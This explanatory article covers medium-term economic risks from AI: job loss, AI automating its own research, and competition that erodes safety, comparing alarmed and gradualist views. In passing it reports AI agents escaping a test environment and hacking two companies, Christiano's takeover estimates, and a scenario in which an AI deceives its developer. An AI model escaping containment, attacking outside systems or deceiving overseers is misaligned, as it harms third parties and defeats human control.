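# Economic disruption from AI in the medium term: job loss, self-accelerating progress and competition over safety

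## What the risk consists of, and the terms needed to follow it

Medium-term economic disruption from artificial intelligence (AI) covers three dangers that could arrive within years rather than generations. First, AI may take over work faster than economies can find new work for the people it displaces. Second, AI systems may do a growing share of the research on improving AI, so that progress speeds itself up and outpaces attempts to understand or regulate it. Third, competition among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may push each of them to spend less on safety than it would without rivals.

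Catalogues of AI risk tend to list job loss, self-accelerating progress and competition over safety separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes mass unemployment as a "systemic" risk, meaning one that nobody intends and that results from many separate decisions. It places self-improving AI under the problem of machines pursuing the wrong goals, and treats racing as an amplifier of every other risk. This is a reasonable way to sort risks by cause, but there is also a case for taking the three together, because the decision underlying each has much the same structure.

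An accountancy firm that hands its routine work to AI saves on salaries, and a rival that refuses may lose clients on price. An AI company that has its models write the code for their successors gets to the next model sooner. A company that cuts a month from its safety testing can release a month earlier. Each choice makes sense for the firm that makes it. But when every firm does the same, none gains an advantage over the others, and the harms remain. Fewer people have wages to spend, research moves too fast for its own staff to check, and less-tested systems are in wide use. Some of these harms also reach the firms, which need customers and would suffer from a serious AI accident along with everyone else.

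Social scientists call this a collective action problem. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) describes it as a situation in which what is best for each AI project differs from what is best for all of them together. The standard worry for advanced AI is that projects will cut corners on safety to be first. Much of the disagreement is about how well the description fits. Savings on wages may lead to lower prices and new jobs, and a developer with a reputation to lose has its own reasons to be careful.

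The three dangers also have a product in common, AI that writes software. Developers sell it to other firms, and *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Tawil 2026), reports that leading engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say they have almost entirely automated their own coding with it. This is an example of "AGI profit–R&D synergy", Baum's term for any case in which research towards artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across the board) makes money in the short run. Baum warned that such synergy would make the research harder to govern, though in 2020 he left open whether it would occur.

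### What "medium term" means

Writing on AI's effects long fell into two groups, one about harms already visible and the other about machines far beyond human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019) pointed to the gap between them and proposed a rough test for what belongs there. AI in this middle range works at a much greater scale than the AI of 2019 and may steer outcomes that no single person or firm decides, such as those of a market. But it is still mostly people who develop and deploy it. One of the paper's examples was loss of livelihoods, which is already a concern on a small scale and would be a different kind of problem on a large one.

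Baum built on this a year later and considered six ways to draw the line: by date, by how feasible the AI is, by how certain, by how capable, by the size of its impact and by urgency. He settled on a mixture of these. Near-term AI is AI that people already have or are now building with "a clear path" to putting it into use. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything in between. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopted these definitions and allowed for some overlap.

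Baum acknowledged a drawback of this mixture. Software fitted to a B-52 bomber today would count as near-term even though it might still be flying in the 2050s, while human-level AI built in ten years would count as long-term. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) had already criticized a related habit of applying such labels sometimes to the technology and sometimes to its effects, although a system in use now can have effects that take decades to play out. Baum, writing in 2019 and 2020, also expected the boundaries to shift, and they have, since AI that then needed research breakthroughs is now on sale.

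For economic questions, it is more useful to define the medium term by dates and the state of society. The period is roughly the next few years to two decades, when AI is far more capable than it is now but institutions such as firms, wages, courts and elected governments still resemble today's.

Present harms from AI differ from the medium-term dangers. They include biased hiring software, crashes of driverless cars and leaks of personal data, and they mostly affect particular people or places. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database documents more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. In the most extreme scenarios, humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

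That far boundary is not firm. Grey and Segerie class an economy destabilised by mass unemployment as a catastrophe rather than an existential risk, because a society can recover from it. But AI research that accelerated fast enough would shorten the medium term, and a safety failure brought on by a race could be as bad as the most extreme scenarios. "Medium term" therefore refers to when a danger would arise, not how bad it could get.

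Focusing on the medium term also affects what counts as evidence. Parson and colleagues observe that people who study immediate harms have a record to examine, and people who study superintelligence can reason from assumptions about the machine. People who study the medium term can do little of either. They have early employment figures, economic models, experiments and company behaviour, none of which settles much on its own.

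### Tasks, exposure and displacement

A job consists of several tasks. A pharmacist, for example, counts tablets, checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations and talks to customers. A machine that counts tablets takes over one of these tasks, but the pharmacist still has a job. Economists who model automation therefore start from tasks rather than whole jobs.

*AI exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or that researchers observe it doing. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks and AI could do six, the exposure is 60 percent. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) divides the existing measures into two families. Measures of theoretical capability estimate whether an AI system could help someone finish a task much faster at comparable quality. Measures of observed usage record what people do with a system such as Anthropic's Claude. Both are imperfect, because capability measures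 count tasks that nobody yet uses AI for, and usage records from one chatbot omit what people do with other companies' products.

Neither kind measures jobs lost. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) states that exposure is "neither adoption nor an employment outcome". The bookkeeper's employer may not buy the software, or may buy it and take on more clients.

Averages can also hide how exposure varies across the tasks in a job. Suppose AI could do half of every task in one job, and all of half the tasks but none of the rest in another. Both jobs average 50 percent, but the worker in the second can move to the tasks that AI cannot do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* therefore reserves the label "Displacement roles" for jobs with high average exposure and little variation among their tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026),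 which measures exposure as the working time that AI could save, adds that tasks must often be done in sequence. If a partner needs two days to approve a contract, the client still waits two days even when AI drafts it in a minute.

Tawil treats task-based estimates as an upper limit on displacement. One well-known estimate is that GPT-4, together with software likely to be built around it, could speed up more than half the tasks of over 46 percent of workers. Speeding up a task is far from replacing the worker, so the figure is far too high as a forecast of job losses. But the limit applies only to GPT-4 and that software, and models have improved a great deal since then.

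*Displacement* means that AI does work once done by people. It can happen through layoffs or through reduced hiring. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. The supermarket could dismiss three cashiers, or it could wait for three to leave and not fill their posts. In the second case nobody is laid off, and the loss falls on some school-leaver who would have got the job and will never know it. Tawil sees the same possibility in law, consulting and finance, where firms might keep their senior people and hire fewer juniors each year, a change that would not appear in layoff announcements.

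### Feedback loops, externalities and the prisoner's dilemma

A *positive feedback loop* is a process whose output returns as input and produces more output. When someone holds a microphone too close to its loudspeaker, the speaker's sound goes back into the microphone and comes out louder each time, until it becomes a shriek. "Positive" here means self-reinforcing, not good.

Such loops differ in strength. Compound interest is one example. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes calculated that £40,000 of Elizabeth I's share of Francis Drake's plunder, growing at 3¼ percent a year, would have become about £4 billion by the time he wrote. That growth rate stayed constant, but for progress to accelerate in the sense that matters to AI, the rate itself has to keep rising. A loop can also fade, as the echo between a microphone and a loudspeaker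 does when they are far enough apart. The fact that AI helps to build better AI shows that a loop exists, but not how strong it is.

An *externality* is a cost that a firm's decision imposes on others, and which the firm therefore ignores when deciding. For example, a bar that stays open until 3 a.m. earns more money but keeps its neighbours awake. Benefits can also go to others. Baum notes that chip manufacturers might be able to make AI developers cooperate, but they have little reason to try because most of the benefit would go to other people.

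A *prisoner's dilemma* arises when rivals impose such costs on each other. The name comes from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. Suppose two bakeries on the same street each earn £1,000 a week if both close on Sundays. If only one opens, it earns £1,200 and the other earns £700. If both open, they split the same customers, pay extra wages and earn £850 each.

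| | Other bakery closes | Other bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| You close | £1,000 | £700 |
| You open | £1,200 | £850 |

*Your weekly earnings, with invented figures*

Opening pays better in both columns. Game theorists call a choice that is best whatever the other side does a *dominant strategy*. So both bakeries open, and both end up £150 a week poorer than if they had stayed shut. A rule that binds both owners helps, but persuading one to be public-spirited does not help much, because that owner then earns only £700.

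If the bakery that opened alone earned only £950 because its regulars disliked the change, staying closed would be the better response to a closed rival, and both could stay closed without any rule. Much of the argument about AI companies is over which table of payoffs describes their situation.

### Where the three worries came from

Job loss is the oldest of these worries. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to withdraw his earlier view that workers gained from machines like everyone else. He now thought that replacing labour with machinery was "often very injurious" to them. Because of competition between countries, he still did not want the state to discourage machinery. If it did, he argued, capital would go abroad and take all its demand for labour with it.

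In 1930 Keynes predicted that his readers would hear a great deal about "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

The idea of self-accelerating progress goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and "it will no longer be necessary for people to work", so the paper already raised both self-accelerating progress and job loss. In 1965 Good called the idea the "intelligence explosion", the name still used today. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, which is a reason to be cautious about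 predicted dates.

Muehlhauser also quotes a 1966 text by Cade, who expected nations to race to build superhuman machines because any nation led by one would dominate the rest. Formal study of such races began about four decades later. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addressed the objection that regulation to slow AI must fail because jurisdictions compete. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then described a collective action problem in which an AI disaster would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. The best-known early model is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which describes teams reducing their precautions step by step in a "race to the bottom".

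Shulman and Armstrong had competition between states in mind and compared it to the nuclear arms race. Their abstract was posted on a blog in 2011, and a reader asked in the comments whether a corporate arms race should be considered too.

At the end of 2026, the race is between companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell the strongest publicly available models and overtake one another every few months. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. The companies' systems work as *agents*, meaning they carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, instead of only answering a question. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they are not far behind on office work. Tawil describes an OpenAI test built from tasks in 44 occupations, which took experienced professionals seven hours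 on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model released in March 2026, at least as good as the human's 83 percent of the time. The judges compared finished tasks, and doing a job involves more than that. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

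## The view that job loss, faster AI research and competition reinforce one another

Job loss, faster AI research and competition can each be slowed. Workers who lose one kind of job can move to another if they have enough time, researchers can check what an AI system has built before they rely on it, and a company that sees trouble coming can stop. The most alarmed view is that each danger makes the others harder to slow: faster research gives workers less time to move, money that employers would once have spent on wages pays for still faster research, and competition keeps any one company from stopping.

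Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closest to making the whole argument. Others argue for parts of it: Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks; Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation; the forecasters of the AI Futures Project; and the AI company employees who signed a petition in July 2026. They disagree about the likely outcome. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good, while Christiano thinks that if development continues at full speed, there is about a 50% chance of an AI takeover within three years.

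### Amodei's forecast of job loss

In a May 2025 interview, Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), which published the interview, described how he and others expected this to happen. Models keep improving while the government says little and most people pay no attention. Then, "almost overnight", executives notice how much they could save. They stop creating new posts and refilling old ones, then replace existing workers with AI. In one scenario Amodei thought very possible, the economy grows by 10 percent a year while a fifth of people have no job.

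Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and explained why he did not expect displaced workers to find other work as they usually have. He compared AI with farm machinery. Early machines made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Even when machines did 90 percent of the work, a farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories and later to offices. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI taking the same course.

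One reason is the speed of AI progress. He wrote that in two years models went from barely finishing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers, and that people cannot change occupations that quickly. He granted that speed alone would make the transition unusually painful but would not prevent a recovery.

His argument that the loss would last depends mostly on his second reason, breadth. Someone who cannot find a first job in finance can usually try consulting or law, which call for similar abilities, but AI is improving at all three at once. Farmhands who lost their work could move to factories, but AI would also be good at many of the new jobs that normally appear after old ones go, so machines would fill those jobs from the start.

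The third reason is that AI matches less able workers before more able ones. Amodei says that Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he sees the same progression beginning in other office work. If that continues, AI will displace people according to their general ability rather than their trade. Retraining can teach a bookkeeper a new trade but can do little to raise general ability, and Amodei fears an "underclass" of people who are unemployed or on very low wages.

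He adds that AI companies can close the gaps that earlier machines left for people. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load it, but when an AI model fails at a task, its developer can collect examples of the failure and train the next model on them. Early image generators, for instance, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought this limitation was permanent.

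Amodei also answers several objections. He says his forecast already accounts for slow adoption. He suspects that AI able to do most jobs will exist in much less than five years, and the forecast's range allows for firms that take longer to use it. Another objection rests on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise where its relative strength is greatest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, the small costs of dealing with the person could outweigh the gain from trade, and that any remaining wage might be very low.

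The forecast is hard to check because its wording has changed. Axios reported that AI could "wipe out" the jobs. In the January essay, Amodei first writes that AI could "displace" them and later refers to jobs "being disrupted", which could describe a job that changes a great deal but survives. The forecast period also runs until May 2030. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This does not contradict the forecast, since Amodei had said in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

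Amodei's tone has since softened. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him in May 2026 as "changing the narrative". A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejected the role of "prophet of doom" and predicted new opportunities, including billion-dollar companies created by one person. But he also wrote of a "decent possibility" that significant job loss would be enduring, whereas in 2025 he had spoken of a spike in unemployment. He now worries that the economy could get stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality.

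Others share his concern. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, AI researchers and executives signed a short statement called "We Must Act Now". According to the law firm CMS (2026), the signers warned of a transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

### How wages could pay for better AI

An insurer that pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process claims would save $40,000 if an AI company did the work for $10,000. The AI company could put that $10,000 towards its next model, which might be able to do the work of the clerk's supervisor. The clerk would have $50,000 less to spend, which could hurt other businesses. The combined argument depends on such replacements happening across the economy and speeding up with each round.

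*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. The filing does not show how much of that money would otherwise have been spent on wages. In his January essay, Amodei distinguishes customers who want "cost savings", meaning the same work from fewer people, from those who want "innovation", meaning more work from the same people. Both kinds pay for the software, so the loop can continue for some time without putting anyone out of work, and low unemployment does not show that it has stopped.

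The second link, from revenue to chips, is the best documented, and much of the spending depends on future revenue. When Amodei's essay came out in January, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was still "hugely unprofitable" and had told investors it would break even by the end of 2028. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. By then it had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

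The large technology companies are spending on the same scale. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, or roughly $740 billion in total. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

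Next, the chips and a growing number of AI researchers have to produce better models. AI already does some of this work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, though that share does not measure how much faster the company's research goes. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The forecast is that AI will eventually do all of the work. Amodei wrote in January that the loop was "gathering steam month by month" and might be one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself.

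The last link in the loop, from better models back to labour, is still mostly a forecast. Models keep improving at office tasks, but employers may not need fewer people as a result. Investment plans give some idea of what investors are counting on. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that build on them earning around $3 trillion a year, and a good part of that would probably have to come out of payrolls. The companies involved may therefore need to displace workers to repay their debts, even though the loop began without mass displacement.

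### The possibility of a bust

That dependence is also the best reason to doubt the loop. If customers do not find enough value in AI, revenue will fall short of the commitments, lenders will withdraw and chip orders will fall sharply. Anthropic's growth had already slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than they took in. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on AI. On this account, the main danger in the medium term is a financial crash.

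One reply is that growth of 47 percent a quarter, if it lasted a year, would multiply Anthropic's revenue by 4.7, to about $80 billion a quarter, and make commitments of $895 billion look much less strange. Amodei also points out that every few months people decide that AI is "hitting a wall", while its measured abilities have climbed steadily. But investors can lose their money on a technology that works, as many did on Britain's railways in the 1840s. The better reply is that the chips and models would survive a crash, and new owners could buy them cheaply and carry on.

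This suggests that a bust would probably delay the disruption rather than prevent it. A delay would still matter, because the alarm is largely about speed. A slump of several years would give workers and regulators some of the time they are said to lack.

Heavy investment also makes a deliberate slowdown harder. Amodei observed in January that data centres already accounted for a substantial share of US economic growth, which gave the government and the technology companies a shared financial interest. He called this "the trap", because AI is "such a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to place any restraint on it.

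### The warnings of November 2026

If AI research does keep accelerating itself, the result could be much worse than unemployment. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

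Christiano explained himself in Toronto on 9–11 November, at a lecture series that Hinton hosts. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening, in which he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the odds of a takeover within the three years at "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible.

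His estimate for the coming year alone is lower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he said the risk looks more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He thinks there is perhaps a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives in the same period if the industry does not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, and these are one expert's judgements, not the output of a model.

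Christiano's main evidence is mathematics, where AI produced a surge of new results in October 2026 that, in his view, surpassed the previous decade's advances. Scott (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports that this led Christiano to ask what would happen if machine learning, the field that produces AI, saw a similar surge. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and more constrained by a shortage of computing power. However, AI companies put far more money and attention into automating their own research than anyone put into mathematics. The analogy is reasonable, but the concession is a large one, because a computer can often check a proof quickly, while testing a new training method requires running it on chips that other experiments also need.

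Christiano connects this danger to competition. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. A company with a year's lead could use part of that year to work on safety, but only if nobody steals the methods that produced the lead. He thinks adequate security would take at least months, and he admits few people share his view.

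Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Hinton as saying that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human oversight of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He also expects smaller-scale trouble first. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports his warning that AI could cause a serious accident by the end of 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out the power supply or the financial system.

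### Why nobody stops, and the petition for a way to do so

Many people who hold this view work at the AI companies themselves. They say they continue because a company that slows down alone loses ground and makes the world little safer. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers made this argument publicly in a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Yet "intense competitive pressure", they wrote, discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

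The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text. At the first count, a little under half of the signers worked at Anthropic, and those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together made up about 4 percent of the three companies' staff.

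According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the petition makes three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. A reader could accept the first two and doubt the third. None of them is about jobs, so the petition supports only part of the combined argument.

The petition's evidence of a race is testimony from people who feel the pressure. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, for example, wrote that competition by default rewards whoever will "move fastest and accept the most risk". But Anthropic has argued that rivals can also push one another's safety standards up. A developer can also stop alone, at least briefly. In July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into two other companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause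 model training, Axios reported. It is less clear whether a developer could stay stopped for months while its rivals kept going.

Governments reason the same way. According to Axios, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei had made a version of this argument in January, when he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would carry on. He proposed denying them advanced chips to give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. Six months later he signed a petition for tools that could slow all AI developers.

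Some of the people most worried about AI thought the petition was too mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of human extinction, objected to its opening line, which describes a "dramatically better future" as "not guaranteed". He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

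Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was more encouraged by it. In his group's scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), an American company hands its research over to AI while a Chinese rival follows close behind. In one of the two endings, the company continues despite signs that the AI is deceiving it, because it fears losing its lead. Mowshowitz reports that after the petition appeared, Kokotajlo revised his published odds and became substantially more optimistic that people would choose a safer course. Kokotajlo described both the old and new numbers as guesses.

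## The view that economies will adjust gradually

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy about as thoroughly and as slowly as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to take decades to change how people work, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and because they think people can steer it in the meantime. The essay reads like a rebuttal of *AI 2027*, which came out two weeks earlier, in April 2025, but the timing was a coincidence.

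The economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu also expects modest effects over the next decade, based on a calculation. Other economists stress that AI takes over tasks more readily than whole jobs.

### From a new model to a changed workplace

In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan described four stages by which AI reaches the economy. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a coding agent, and early adopters learn to use them. Finally, organisations restructure around the products. Narayanan thinks this last stage will take decades and has barely started, even in software, where people adopted AI early.

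The argument relies on delays that come after invention, so it can hold even if invention is fast. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, but they accept that models may keep improving quickly.

Unreliability holds back AI products. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a firm can give it only those. Or it might fail at any task 30 percent of the time, in which case nobody can trust it to do anything important unsupervised. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases. When the team measured reliability separately, it found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points across models released over about two years, while accuracy had risen sharply. Tawil points out that even if a system is right 99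 percent of the time, someone may still have to check all of its work.

Tests can miss such failures. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data in effect included the diagnosis the tool was meant to predict.

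Adoption is slow for other reasons too. Experienced employees know a lot that nobody has written down, and firms may not want to share confidential data with an AI company that could learn from it. It is often unclear who is liable when an AI system makes an expensive mistake, and licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what software may do. Reorganisation is even harder because many people have to agree to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

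### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. A typical factory then had one large steam engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, left everything else as it was, and gained little. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor draw on, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900.

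The big gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. This required different buildings and new ways of hiring and training workers. Factory productivity surged only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's station opened.

Computers took less time, but the delay was still long. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal (2026), in *What is really happening to jobs?*, note that American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable gains did not appear until the late 1990s. Firms first had to buy other software, retrain staff and reorganise.

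The delay could be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. Electrification needed power stations and wiring, while most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. AI agents can also help firms reorganise, by drafting new procedures and connecting old databases, which electric motors could not do. New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older rivals, which Tawil lists among the reasons some people expect faster layoffs. Forty years therefore seems too long for AI, but these differences do not show that five years would be enough.

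### Whether AI is already spreading faster

The main objection to the gradual view is that people have adopted AI unusually quickly. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Robinson, 2026) reports research showing that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 40 percent of US adults were using generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years.

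Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a product overnight, but its economic effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Most users turned to AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Chatbots were also easier to adopt than computers, because anyone could try one for free while computers were expensive.

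ChatGPT's later growth has weakened part of this reply. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that its growth had slowed sharply after the first two months, because it then took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. In September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Their distinction between access and use has held up better. Mahoney and colleagues report that over 40 percent of employed Americans use AI at work, but Census Bureau data show that only about 20 percent of firms do. Most firms that have adopted it use it in one or two departments, or only occasionally.

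Critics can also point to limits that AI has since overcome. In April 2026 Tawil suggested that AI's success at coding might be an exception, citing ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments on which the best models had scored under 1 percent in March. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In July, three months before the surge of mathematical results that alarmed Christiano, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries.

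Narayanan and Kapoor answered this kind of objection in advance. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that their forecast does not assume AI's abilities will "hit a wall", so a breakthrough should not count against it, nor a disappointing model for it. Narayanan also expects AI to do best where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics.

The reply is consistent, but better models could still undermine the forecast. Reliability depends partly on the model, and if it improved as fast as scores on ARC-AGI-3, one of the main obstacles to adoption would shrink. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, adds that effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan has made a claim that events could refute. He says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are costly, and running without human supervision. If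 many firms started using agents with all three, it would be strong evidence against the gradual view.

### Why automating tasks may not eliminate jobs

In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Robinson reports that the US regulator has now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and that there is a shortage of radiologists. In *Messy Jobs* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu explain such cases by arguing that the tasks in most jobs belong together. A radiologist reads scans, but also compares them with the patient's history, decides which cases are urgent and signs the report.

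Narayanan makes the same argument about software engineers. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and everything else took as long as before, an engineer could finish only about 1.5 times as much work.

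Radiology is a favourable example, though, because an ageing population needs more scans and the law usually requires a doctor to sign the report. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan acknowledges that the projected growth in radiology jobs does not seem to come from anything radiologists do better than AI. If legal responsibility is protecting these jobs, workers who do not need a licence have less protection. New tasks might replace the ones they lose, but MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* quotes Acemoglu as saying that nobody yet knows where those tasks will come from.

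### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which relates cost savings in one activity to productivity across the economy. For example, if an activity makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 10 percent cheaper, overall productivity rises by about 0.2 percent. The approximation works best for small changes.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, Acemoglu applied this to AI over ten years. He took 19.9 percent as the share of tasks exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those. For the saving in labour costs he used 27 percent, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support. Labour accounts for only part of the cost of these tasks, about 57 percent. Multiplying the four numbers gives:

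0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7 percent

Acemoglu's published upper estimate is slightly lower, a 0.66 percent rise over the decade in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital), or less than 0.07 percent a year. Allowing for extra investment, he expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 percent to US GDP over the same period. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts this with a Goldman Sachs forecast of a 7 percent rise in world GDP. Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

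*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used newer experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks to project how far improvements in AI models would raise workers' productivity over ten years. It kept the shares of 19.9 and 57 percent but put the productivity gain at 175 percent, which gave an overall gain of 19.9 percent. This is about 30 times Acemoglu's result, but the two are not directly comparable. Acemoglu's formula uses the saving in labour costs, and a worker whose productivity rises by 175 percent produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent. The newer calculation also leaves out the share of tasks that firms would find profitable to automate. The table shows the result of using the 64 percent saving in Acemoglu's formula, with and without his 23 percent limit.

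| Saving in labour costs | 23% of exposed tasks profitable | All exposed tasks profitable |
|---|---|---|
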